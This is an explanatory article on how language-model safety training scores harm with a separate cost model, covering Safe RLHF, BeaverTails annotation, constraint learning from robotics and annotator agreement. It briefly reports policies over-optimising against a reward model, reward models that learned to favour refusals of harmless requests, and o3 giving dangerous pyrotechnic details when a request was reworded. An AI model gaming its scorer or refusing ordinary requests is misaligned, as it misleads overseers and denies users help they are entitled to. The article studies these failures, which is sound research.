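# Cost models trained on harmful examples in language-model safety training

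## Why harm is scored separately from helpfulness

Companies that release large language models want them to do what people ask and to avoid helping anyone do harm. One way to pursue the second aim is to have people mark which of a model's responses are harmful, then train on the result. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used such marks to train a cost model, which scores any response for harm, and then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping that score under a limit. Other methods train directly against the marked responses, without a cost model. With all of these methods, it is uncertain whether a model trained on a finite set of examples learns where harm begins or only learns to avoid similar texts.

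### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Given a user's text, the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could give and draws one, so the same prompt can get different responses. A model viewed as a rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that language models are simpler than the textbook case because the whole response usually counts as a single action, the reward arrives once, at the end, and the response does not determine the next prompt.

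Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on human judgments. Developers start with a model that already answers questions, called the policy. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model on many thousands of these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. The policy then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

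What links comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person ranks one response above the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two responses, and *R* is the reward model's score. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers the first response. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 82%, because the formula uses only the difference, so the zero point of an ordinary reward model has no meaning.

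The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score hard enough will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. The usual guard is a penalty for drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training, the reference model, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the two move apart:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

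The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained policy gives it 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3.0. With β at 0.1, that response's reward falls by 0.3. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which leaves it less room to change in ways that raise the score.

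### Two questions in one verdict

One response can be both more helpful and more harmful than another, so "which is better?" may have no single answer. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions that the activity is illegal. Response B, as worded in their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), explains that the career "requires careful planning, patience, and above all, a strong mental state", and then starts to give the steps. B is more helpful because it does what the user asked, in good order and at length, but it is also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore judge the two qualities separately, ranking B above A for helpfulness and A above B for harmlessness. They also give each response its own yes-or-no harm label, which is +1 for B and −1 for A.

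Scoring harm separately from helpfulness depends on a narrow definition of helpfulness. In *BeaverTails*, a dataset built for this kind of training, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) define it as how well a response addresses the prompt, whatever the consequences. By this definition, accurate instructions for making methamphetamine are helpful, though they are also extremely harmful. They judge harm on the prompt and response together, so a nasty question with a good answer can be rated harmless even if it contains alarming words.

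An annotator who has to give one verdict must decide how much help is worth how much harm, with no guidance on how to weigh them. Most people would readily choose the refusal in the case of the would-be serial killer. Ordinary cases are harder, such as a curt refusal against a good answer about medicines that contains one risky line. If annotators split evenly on that pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so the reward model learns to rate the two responses the same. If 60% prefer the refusal, it scores 0.41 higher. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately keeps information that the single verdict loses. Perhaps 95% of annotators would agree on each question, which gives a gap of 2.94 in favor of the answer on helpfulness and 2.94 in favor of the refusal on harm.

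Dai and colleagues tried both kinds of annotation on responses from their first round of training. Workers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. Workers who ranked helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When researchers checked a tenth of the work, their approval rate was at least 90% for the separate rankings and below 80% for the single preferences. A policy trained on the single preferences became notably more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness than the policy trained on separate scores.

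The gain in agreement is modest and may not carry over to other data. Ji and colleagues also had workers rank the two qualities separately. In the larger version of their dataset, agreement was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as Dai and colleagues got from the single verdict. Agreement was higher on the yes-or-no safety label, at 81.68%. People seem to find it easier to say whether a response is harmful than which of two is worse.

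Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict inside the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness in separate sessions. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. If the two qualities were unrelated, it would have scored near chance, so the lower score means that they conflict, as one would expect if people prefer long, obliging answers when judging helpfulness and refusals when judging harmlessness. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, the strong models that are good at recognising helpfulness also tend to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa.

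It is less clear whether one model can learn both. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture could, and that larger models did better. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, are more pessimistic. They trained 54 reward models on the data from Bai and colleagues, some on the helpful part, some on the harmless part and some on both. Of the test items that at least one specialised model got right, the mixed models got only 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This comparison is harsh, because two specialised models with opposite biases will between them get nearly every item right, sometimes only because of those biases. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues found that size helps. So the claim that a single score cannot work is too strong. A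 better reason for keeping two scores is that a developer can set a limit on harm if it is scored separately.

### The cost model and its limit

A limit on harm needs a fixed reference point, which the Bradley–Terry model does not provide. If two responses have harm scores of 5 and 3, the model gives an 88% chance that people will call the first more harmful. It gives the same chance for scores of −3 and −5. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both responses in a pair are harmful or both are harmless. To fix this, Dai and colleagues train the cost model on the harm labels as well as the comparisons, so that a score above zero means harmful and a score below zero means harmless.

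With *C* for the cost model's score, the aim is now to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping harm under the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The condition after "subject to" is the constraint, and *d* is a margin that the developer chooses. Both averages are taken over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. Dai and colleagues wanted to require a harm score of zero or less for every response, but there is no straightforward way to guarantee that with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead. The drift penalty stays in place. They enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the harm score that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it.

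Subtracting harm from helpfulness at a fixed rate and maximising the remainder would let help offset harm. If the instructions for the would-be killer have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2, both come to 3 at a rate of one to one. If the cost limit applied to each response, the instructions would fail it whatever their reward. A limit on the average cost is less strict, since enough harmless responses can make up for a harmful one.

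Developers of more recent systems still score safety separately but combine it with helpfulness in other ways. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety scorer on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which rates helpfulness and compliance with a written safety policy, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two. A response that clearly breaks the policy gets 0 for safety, so it scores 0 overall however useful it is. A refusal that offers some sensible alternatives might get 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so scores 0.4. With this method developers don't have to set a limit on harm, but helpfulness can still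 outweigh a small breach of the policy. A very helpful response that breaks the policy slightly, with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, scores 0.45 and beats the refusal.

### What to do with a harmful example

Response B and its label can be used to train a cost model, which then scores whatever the policy writes, including responses that no person has read. A developer can also skip the cost model and train the policy directly on the pair, making A more probable relative to B. Direct preference optimization, which Lambert describes as a simpler way to solve the RLHF problem, works on pairs like this. If the developer has only B, they can train the policy to make it less probable, as unlikelihood training and negative preference optimization do.

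However a harmful example is used in training, its harm is mixed with a particular topic, tone and vocabulary. A policy can lower its harm score by tracking what made the response harmful, or by avoiding the wording or form of the examples, which is called surface avoidance. The two may look identical on prompts like those in training, so telling them apart requires looking beyond those prompts. Three tests can do this.

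A model that has learned the boundary between harmful and harmless requests should favour answering a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Declining such a request is called over-refusal. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their models on XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes safe questions like this with unsafe ones. The models trained only on harmlessness data preferred the right response 98.67% of the time when it was to refuse, but only 5.76% of the time when it was to answer, where chance would give 50%. They had learned little more than to favour refusals, which a reader could not tell from the first figure alone.

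The cost model must also recognize harm that does not look like its training examples. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's earlier model o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details of how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise but flatly refused the one phrased a little more suspiciously, even though the information was equally dangerous both times. This is an anecdote from one pair of prompts, and OpenAI had trained o3 to refuse according to the apparent intent of the request, without the constraint that Dai and colleagues use.

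A scorer may be accurate on a fixed set of responses and still fail once a policy is trained against it, because training pushes the policy towards responses that are scored wrongly. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to check. The two scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out model did. With a cost model, the corresponding failure is a policy that keeps its harm score under the limit with responses that people would still call harmful. A held-out scorer can reveal some of these responses, but it was trained on the same kind of data from the same annotators, and it won't reveal harms that both scorers miss.

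## What harmful examples can and cannot reveal about a boundary

Roboticists have worked on a similar problem for years. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Its owner would find that rule hard to write as a formula and might never think to mention it. Constraint learning infers such rules from examples of behaviour. The examples usually come from an expert who already obeys the rule, so the learner never sees a broken plate and must infer what is forbidden from what the expert avoids. Harm labels are more direct evidence, but many different rules can fit either kind of example, and the research on robots helps show which further examples narrow the choice.

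### Working out what an expert avoids

An observer can learn from an expert's detour only if they know what the expert wants. If a driver who always takes the shortest route goes around a field, every shorter route through the field was presumably off limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It needs safe demonstrations, the cost that the expert was minimising, and a description of how the robot can move. It generates lower-cost trajectories (complete paths from start to goal) and treats each of them as unsafe. It then looks for a set of forbidden places that includes at least one place on each of these trajectories but none that the expert visited.

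Their simplest example is a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. Any square might be forbidden, so at the start there are 2²⁵ possible regions, about 33.6 million. Four safe demonstrations cross 17 of the squares, which leaves 8 undecided and 2⁸ = 256 possible regions. Adding the lower-cost trajectories leaves only 3. In all three, six of the eight squares are forbidden, along with at least one of the other two. No further demonstration can determine which, because no lower-cost path goes through just one of them.

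An unsafe trajectory is weak evidence on its own because it shows that something along the path was forbidden, but not what. If a path on this grid has seven squares and its two ends are known to be safe, learning that it is unsafe rules out only the regions that contain none of the five middle squares, which are 1 in 32 of all possible regions. If the path differs from a safe one in only one square, that square must be forbidden, which rules out half of all possible regions. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate unsafe paths by changing a short stretch of a safe one.

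A path proves that a place is forbidden only if everything else on the path is safe, so the path has to enter the forbidden region and leave almost at once. Chou and colleagues show that the learner therefore can't be certain about any place more than one step inside the region. It can use demonstrations to locate the edge, but has to make assumptions about the interior.

All of this assumes that the expert took the best route allowed. When people steered a simulated car imperfectly, a slightly lower-cost path might still have been allowed. Chou and colleagues therefore treated paths that cost less than 90% of the demonstrated one as certainly unsafe and gave those between 90% and 100% a lower probability of being unsafe. The region they recovered was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

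### Why learned constraints forbid too much

Listing every possible region works on a small grid but not for a robot with dozens of joints and speeds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network to judge whether an action is allowed. In their illustration, an agent can reach its goal by either of two bridges, and a lion sits on the lower one, which is the quicker route. The agent practises in a simulator that has no lion. Only the expert's habit of taking the upper bridge shows that something is wrong with the lower one. The method looks for the constraint that makes the expert's behaviour most likely:

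$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid \mathcal{C}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}}{Z_{\mathcal{C}}}$$

Here 𝒞 is the set of forbidden actions, *r*(τᵢ) is the reward of the *i*-th demonstrated trajectory, and β measures how strictly the expert pursues reward. *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory that 𝒞 permits. Suppose β is 1 and there are three routes: the lower bridge with a reward of 3, the upper bridge with 1, and a long, harmless detour with 0. With nothing forbidden, the expert would take the upper bridge only 11% of the time, so ten demonstrations all using it would be very unlikely. Forbidding the lower bridge raises the figure to 73%. Forbidding the detour as well raises it to 100%.

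The best-fitting constraint forbids everything the expert did not do. Anwar and colleagues counter this with a penalty for forbidding actions, which favours the smallest set that explains the demonstrations well. The developer chooses the size of the penalty.

Their experiments show that a test can easily miss the problem. They taught a four-legged simulated robot to keep out of one area, using their own method and a rival adapted from imitation learning, and both did as well as the expert. They then transferred the learned constraints to a different robot and to a version of the first with two legs disabled. Agents that used the rival's constraint never broke the real rule, so they would have scored perfectly on a count of violations alone. But they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rule altogether, even though breaking it ended that agent's run. The constraint ruled out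 so much that the robots could not do their task.

Kim and colleagues call constraint learning ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. If two constraints differ only in places where the expert never goes, the demonstrations fit both equally well. Kim and colleagues report that earlier methods often forbade all behaviour the expert had not shown.

Learners can be too cautious or too permissive. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trace both errors to methods that estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the estimates along the trajectory. A hundred steps at 0.99 each give a product of about 0.37, so a path with no bad step can look unsafe. Yet the learner may still take a step rated near 0.5, where the method is highly uncertain, if the reward is high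 enough.

### Examples that narrow the choice

Expert paths from varied tasks leave less uncertainty about where a boundary lies. Kim and colleagues built a maze whose walls a simulated robot could walk through at a cost, and gave the learner expert paths for ten tasks with different starts and goals. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed, presumably because each had already learned its own false walls. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, since it had to leave open every square that any expert crossed.

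Kim and colleagues argue that recovering a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of place and action, and that the constraint must limit what each of those experts does. On a grid of 25 squares with eight moves from each, that is about 200 policies. They settle for a weaker guarantee. Given enough tasks drawn from one source, the learned constraint keeps the robot nearly as safe as the expert, on average, over new tasks from that source. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from other sources.

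*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) generates the missing unsafe examples from an expert's demonstrations. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then alters the expert's actions slightly, simulates the outcomes, and keeps the altered versions that would have earned more reward. If the expert earned as much reward as the rules allow, these versions must break a rule, so they can serve as unsafe examples without a robot ever carrying them out.

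On four mazes, the forbidden regions learned by Zhang and colleagues' method had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The main competing method scored 0.425, although it also had data from policies that might have broken the rules. The researchers set every method's threshold to mark 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the overlap is better at showing whether a learned region is in the right place than whether it is too large. On five simulated robot tasks, their method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the same competitor.

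The method still relies on a known reward and a near-optimal expert. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues supplied the form of the rule and estimated only the position of a barrier. Their estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fit the assumption of optimality less well. The true position was −3 in both cases.

### A boundary and a keyword

Human labels remove the need to guess what an expert would have done, but the ambiguity remains. Suppose that the harm in a response depends only on how much operational detail it gives, rated from 0 for none to 10 for complete instructions. Annotators label five responses, marking those at levels 1 and 2 harmless and those at levels 7, 8 and 9 harmful. A rule that counts a response as harmful from some level upwards fits these labels if that level is 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The labels provide no basis for choosing among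 these five rules, which give conflicting classifications for every response from level 3 to level 6.

More examples help only if they fall in that gap. A thousand more harmful responses at level 8 would eliminate none of the five rules. One response at level 5 would eliminate two of them if annotators found it harmful and three if they found it harmless. Finding the right rule takes at most three well-chosen labels. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because without those at levels 1 and 2, the rule could start at level 0 and forbid everything.

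Now add an alarming keyword, such as "explosive", that appears in all three harmful responses and in neither of the harmless ones. A rule that looks only for the keyword fits the five labels perfectly. Whether a real cost model would pick up the keyword or the detail is a matter for experiment, since these labels cannot decide it. New responses can, but only some of them:

| New response | Detail rule | Keyword rule |
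|---|---|---|
| Level 8, with the keyword | Harmful | Harmful |
| Level 1, without the keyword | Harmless | Harmless |
| Level 8, without the keyword | Harmful | Harmless |
| Level 1, with the keyword | Harmless | Harmful |

One example from either of the last two rows is enough to tell the rules apart. Instructions at level 8 might use only trade names and so lack the keyword. If annotators label them harmful, the keyword rule is wrong. It is also wrong if annotators label as harmless a level 1 history lesson that mentions explosives.

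Each example alone is consistent with a different rule combining the keyword and the level of detail. The trade-name instructions are consistent with a rule that counts a response as harmful if it has either the keyword or enough detail, and the history lesson is consistent with a rule that requires both. Together, the two examples rule out both of these rules.

These examples are useful because they differ in only one respect from an example that already has a label, like the path that differs from a safe one in a single square. Closeness to the boundary is not enough, because if annotators label a level 5 response containing the keyword as harmful, it helps to place the cutoff but still fits the keyword rule. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a related finding from reasoning tasks, where models learned more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Real responses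 also vary in length, tone and topic, and each feature that happens to correlate with the labels adds another rule that fits them.

### What changes for language models

People who train language models can collect unsafe examples far more easily than roboticists can, because an annotator can label a harmful response without anyone acting on it. They therefore don't need to infer what is forbidden from what an expert avoided. Expert demonstrations can locate the edge of the forbidden region without proving that its interior is forbidden. A dataset of flagrant cases tends to leave the opposite gap, because it covers the interior but provides little evidence about where the edge is. A label on a whole response, like a label on a robot's whole path, also doesn't identify which part is at fault. One bad sentence may account for the label, and rewriting that sentence and asking for a new label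 would help to show whether it does.

Whether a response is harmful depends partly on the prompt. The same table of drug doses may be harmless in reply to a nurse and harmful in reply to someone who has just said they want to poison a relative. In the example above, the cut might be at level 7 for one prompt and level 3 for another. Kim and colleagues could combine ten tasks because a wall is an obstacle whichever way the robot is going. With text, varied prompts are still needed to rule out accidental features such as the keyword, but they may also move the boundary that the examples are meant to locate.

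Text also has no physical dynamics. Chou and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, can work out which alternatives were open to the expert and what each would have earned. But a writer can put any sentence after any other, and a learned reward model, not a known formula, scores the result. A careful writer may leave out a useful fact because it is dangerous, because they forgot it, or because they wanted to be brief. A writer's omission is therefore much weaker evidence of a boundary than a driver's detour.

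The largest difference is that a language model can always refuse. A robot that stands still does not reach its goal, and its reward usually reflects this. A language model can satisfy most constraints on harm by giving every prompt the same short refusal, though a curt refusal could itself harm someone who asks for help in a crisis. The constraint in Safe RLHF sets no minimum for how often the model must answer, so only the reward for helpfulness discourages refusal. Tanwar and Atanasova trained their refusal-prone models on harmlessness data alone, without any such pressure to answer.

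### Whether prohibitions converge

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper from March with no new experiments, argues that harmful examples should be a better guide than preferences. In Cheng's view, which response is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do with the reply. These considerations affect one another, so no finite set of preference comparisons can capture them, and a model trained on such comparisons picks up surface features that go with approval. Cheng's main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

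In Cheng's view, each prohibition either applies or does not, holds independently of the others, can be checked on its own, and stays the same across contexts. Adding a prohibition shrinks the set of permitted responses and never allows something that an earlier one ruled out. Cheng concludes informally that after enough prohibitions, anything still permitted will be roughly acceptable. The argument draws partly on the philosopher Karl Popper's observation that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it.

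The argument works best for written rules. The rule "Give no detail at level 5 or above" sets the boundary directly. Cheng favours Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a language model checks and revises its own responses against written principles. Labelled examples at levels 7, 8 and 9, however, forbid only three responses, and the learner still has to work out what else to forbid. A thousand more labels of the same kind would lengthen the list of forbidden responses without bringing the learned boundary any closer to the true one.

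A set of permitted responses can shrink without getting closer to the right set. Banning the keyword shrinks it, and so does banning all answers. If prohibitions can only remove responses, they can't correct a mistaken prohibition. In the worked example, the history lesson corrects the mistake because annotators labelled it harmless, which makes it a permission. Popper's point applies here too. The lesson is a counterexample to the claim that every response with the keyword is harmful, so a permission can refute a bad rule as decisively as a prohibition can.

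Prohibitions on harm are also less clear-cut than Cheng's four properties suggest. The drug-dose example shows that they can depend on context, and Ji and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed on whether a response was harmful. They agreed even less on rankings, though, so Cheng may be right that people find it easier to judge what is wrong. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive examples, and proposes prohibitions only for matters such as safety and factual accuracy. Dai and colleagues make a similar division between a cost model and a reward model.

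The experiments Cheng cites support the argument less than Cheng claims. One of them tested D2O, a method Cheng describes as learning from dispreferred samples only. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced D2O, did restrict the human labels to harmful responses. But the method also trained the model to favour its own responses over the harmful ones. The model generated eleven of these for each prompt, under varied instructions that included moral guidance.

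Duan and colleagues measured the results with a harm scorer from Dai and colleagues, where lower is better. The original model scored 1.36 and the full method scored −4.27. Without the generated responses, the score was −0.91. When the model generated responses without the guiding instructions, the score was 1.09, only slightly better than the original. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model alternative responses to learn. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so these scores do not show whether the learned boundary holds for prompts from other datasets.

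Another of Cheng's comparisons supports their view better. A model trained by direct preference optimization on pairs from the human-labelled dataset scored −1.02. When they kept the human-labelled harmful responses but replaced the preferred ones with generated text, the score improved to −2.97. This fits the idea that human labels are more reliable for harmful responses than for preferred ones, although the second model also trained on six times as many responses.

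Cheng also cites Yao and colleagues' finding that unlearning, which trains a model to make unwanted responses less likely, matches RLHF on safety with 2% of the computation. When Duan and colleagues applied Yao and colleagues' method to their own harmful examples, the harm score fell only from 1.36 to 1.21. Another of Cheng's cases, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, uses labels for both desirable and undesirable responses.

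For mathematics, Cheng relies on *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). In Cheng's account, training that only penalised wrong solutions matched standard reinforcement learning on two sets of competition problems. The probability taken from wrong solutions moved to others that were already fairly likely under the model, and many of these were right. Such problems have known answers, so a program can check every new solution, however little it resembles earlier ones. There is no equivalent check for harm, and when a harmful response becomes less probable, the most likely alternative may be a paraphrase of it. Training can penalise the paraphrase only if something recognises it as harmful. A cost model is meant to recognise harmful responses, but it has to learn how from a finite set of labelled examples.

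## Collecting and labelling harmful responses

Before training a cost model, developers must decide which responses to show annotators and what to ask about them. Those decisions determine which mistaken rules the labels can exclude. Two overlapping teams at Peking University followed nearly the same steps for BeaverTails (Ji and colleagues) and Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues). They gathered prompts likely to provoke harmful responses and sampled several responses to each from a language model. Annotators labelled every response harmful or harmless, then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

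### Prompts and responses

Ji and colleagues started with more than 28,000 prompts, mostly questions that earlier researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. They kept only the opening question from longer conversations, and the average prompt is under 14 words long. They gave about 7,700 of these prompts to Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often complied with harmful requests. Annotators marked 57% of the 30,207 resulting prompt-response pairs as harmful. In a larger version of the dataset, an average of 3.34 annotators judged each of 99,734 different pairs, producing about 334,000 labels.

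Dai and colleagues collected three to six different responses to each prompt, which gave between three and fifteen pairs to compare. To get variety, they sampled at several temperatures. Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable wording, which it almost never does at 0.001 and often does at 1.2. Less probable responses matter because users may see them too. When Ji and colleagues tested a model after safety training, it still gave some harmful answers at a temperature of 1.0 and far fewer at 0.001.

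Collecting several responses to each prompt also helps to separate harm from topic. A harmful and a harmless response to the same prompt share the topic, so the difference in their labels must come from something else. Sets containing both kinds are common only while the policy often produces harmful responses. If each response has a 50% chance of being harmful, a set of three will include both kinds 75% of the time. If the chance is 5%, this falls to 14%.

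### Labelling the response with its prompt

Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs and weapons
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law or safety
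- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A response counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of them.

The annotators judged each response together with its prompt because either can mislead on its own. In an example from Ji and colleagues' guidelines, someone asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt, and the model answers yes, as long as they control their other sources. The question is innocent, so a label on the prompt alone would miss the harmful answer. Another prompt makes an antisemitic claim. The reply "I agree!" is harmful and a rebuttal would not be, but a prompt label could not distinguish the two. Labelling prompts takes less work because one label covers every possible response, but such labels can only teach a model when to refuse, not how to answer a difficult question well.

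Automatic filters of the time sometimes judged an exchange largely by the wording of its prompt. Ji and colleagues gave four language models 140 hostile prompts, ten for each category, and ran the resulting exchanges through two public moderation tools. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, repeatedly flagged exchanges about sexual content even when the response was appropriate, apparently because of explicit words. It also gave low harm scores to responses about terrorism and animal abuse that human annotators and two AI evaluators all called harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool handled context better but flagged 10% of one model's harmless exchanges about sexual content (one of ten) and 20% of another's (two of ten).

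Developers must also choose whether to judge a response by what the user seems to want or by what someone could do with it. The BeaverTails guidelines apply the second, stricter standard to private information. Under them, a model should not reveal a person's address even to someone who claims to be a relative, because the user's identity can't be verified. Judging by possible misuse makes the label harder to change with a cover story, or with the kind of rephrasing that got dangerous details out of OpenAI's o3. But under this standard, a model would also withhold a table of drug doses from a nurse who needs it. Judging by intent would let the nurse have the table, but annotators would have to guess the user's purpose from a few words.

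Some of the categories depend on local norms. Ji and colleagues put encouraging users to join demonstrations in the same category as arson and incitement to crime, and they treat strong political opinions as unsafe. Annotators elsewhere might apply neither rule. A cost model trained on these labels would learn both rules as part of what "harmful" means, and its single score would not distinguish violations of them from violations of rules about weapons or child abuse.

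### Ranking what the labels leave tied

The harmlessness ranking is meant to show which of two harmful responses is worse, since a yes-or-no label does not. The number of harm categories a response falls under does not show this either, because Ji and colleagues found that a response flagged in several categories need not be more dangerous than one flagged in a single category. Annotators had to rank every harmless response above every harmful one, so the ranking adds information only when both responses in a pair have the same label.

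Among harmless responses, the guidelines favour the one that does most to remove the risk in the prompt. A bare refusal is safe, but a response that adds advice, facts or legal context ranks higher. These rankings provide some training signal for the cost model to assign a lower cost to a considered answer than to a curt one, although both are labelled harmless.

Annotators had to disregard law and morality when ranking responses for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues learned from early discussions that annotators might find this separation artificial, and they wrote one guide to the categories and another to the rankings.

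### Training the annotators

A data-labelling firm recruited about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The firm checked each batch of work before the researchers reviewed a sample of at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled judgements. They did not require full agreement, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have imposed more of their own biases on the data.

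Ji and colleagues rejected every batch in the first two weeks, when annotators labelled and ranked responses in a single step. The researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a false statement is harmful and how a model should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers then separated labelling from ranking and broke the safety judgement into the 14 categories. Agreement in their checks rose by about 15%, and over two months it went from 60–70% to 88–92%.

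Those figures measure how well the annotators learned the researchers' standard, not whether the standard is right or whether other people would accept it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of views in the data. A more varied group might agree less often but reflect more accurately what people consider harmful.

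### What agreement of two in three implies

In Safe RLHF, the annotators agreed with the researchers much more often than with one another. Even with separate rankings, two annotators gave the same answer only about two-thirds of the time. Random answers would match on half of all comparisons, so two-thirds is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

One explanation is that each comparison has a right answer and annotators sometimes miss it. If each is right with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

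$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 66.53% then implies that each annotator is right about 79% of the time. Alternatively, annotators may always agree on clear cases and split evenly on the rest. Agreement of 66.53% would then mean that two-thirds of the comparisons are toss-ups. The two explanations give very different pictures of the same data:

| Judgement | Agreement | If annotators make random mistakes: accuracy of each | If some cases are toss-ups: share of toss-ups |
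|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness ranking | 69.00% | 81% | 62% |
| Safe RLHF, safety ranking | 66.53% | 79% | 67% |
| Safe RLHF, single preference | 61.65% | 74% | 77% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness ranking | 60.91% | 73% | 78% |
| BeaverTails, harm label | 81.68% | 90% | 37% |

The remedy depends on whether annotators disagree because they make random mistakes or because the response is a true toss-up. Majority voting corrects most random mistakes. If annotators are each right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't resolve a true toss-up, because another three annotators could easily reverse the result. The data probably contain both kinds of disagreement, but some evidence suggests that disagreement is not spread evenly. When Ji and colleagues compared human labels with those of GPT-4 and their own moderation model, the three differed more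 over responses from poorly safeguarded models than over responses from safer ones. Two of the three sets of labels came from models, so this is only indirect evidence about disagreement among people.

Labelling errors limit a cost model's measured accuracy. If annotators are right 79% of the time, a model that ranked every pair correctly would match only 79% of their individual rankings. Dai and colleagues report 74.47% for their first cost model, which is not far below that.

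Responses that split annotators evenly are the greater problem for locating the boundary. In the earlier example of responses rated from 0 to 10 for operational detail, one label at level 5 would eliminate two or three of the five remaining rules. If annotators split evenly at that level, which rules are eliminated is a matter of chance. A learner can still find that levels 1 and 2 are harmless and levels 7 to 9 are harmful, but it can't find an exact cutoff in the uncertain range between them. A developer who wants one has to set it in a more precise guideline. Collecting several labels for each response at least shows where the uncertain range lies. The smaller version of BeaverTails has one annotator per response, so its labels don't show which responses annotators would disagree about.

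### New examples in later rounds

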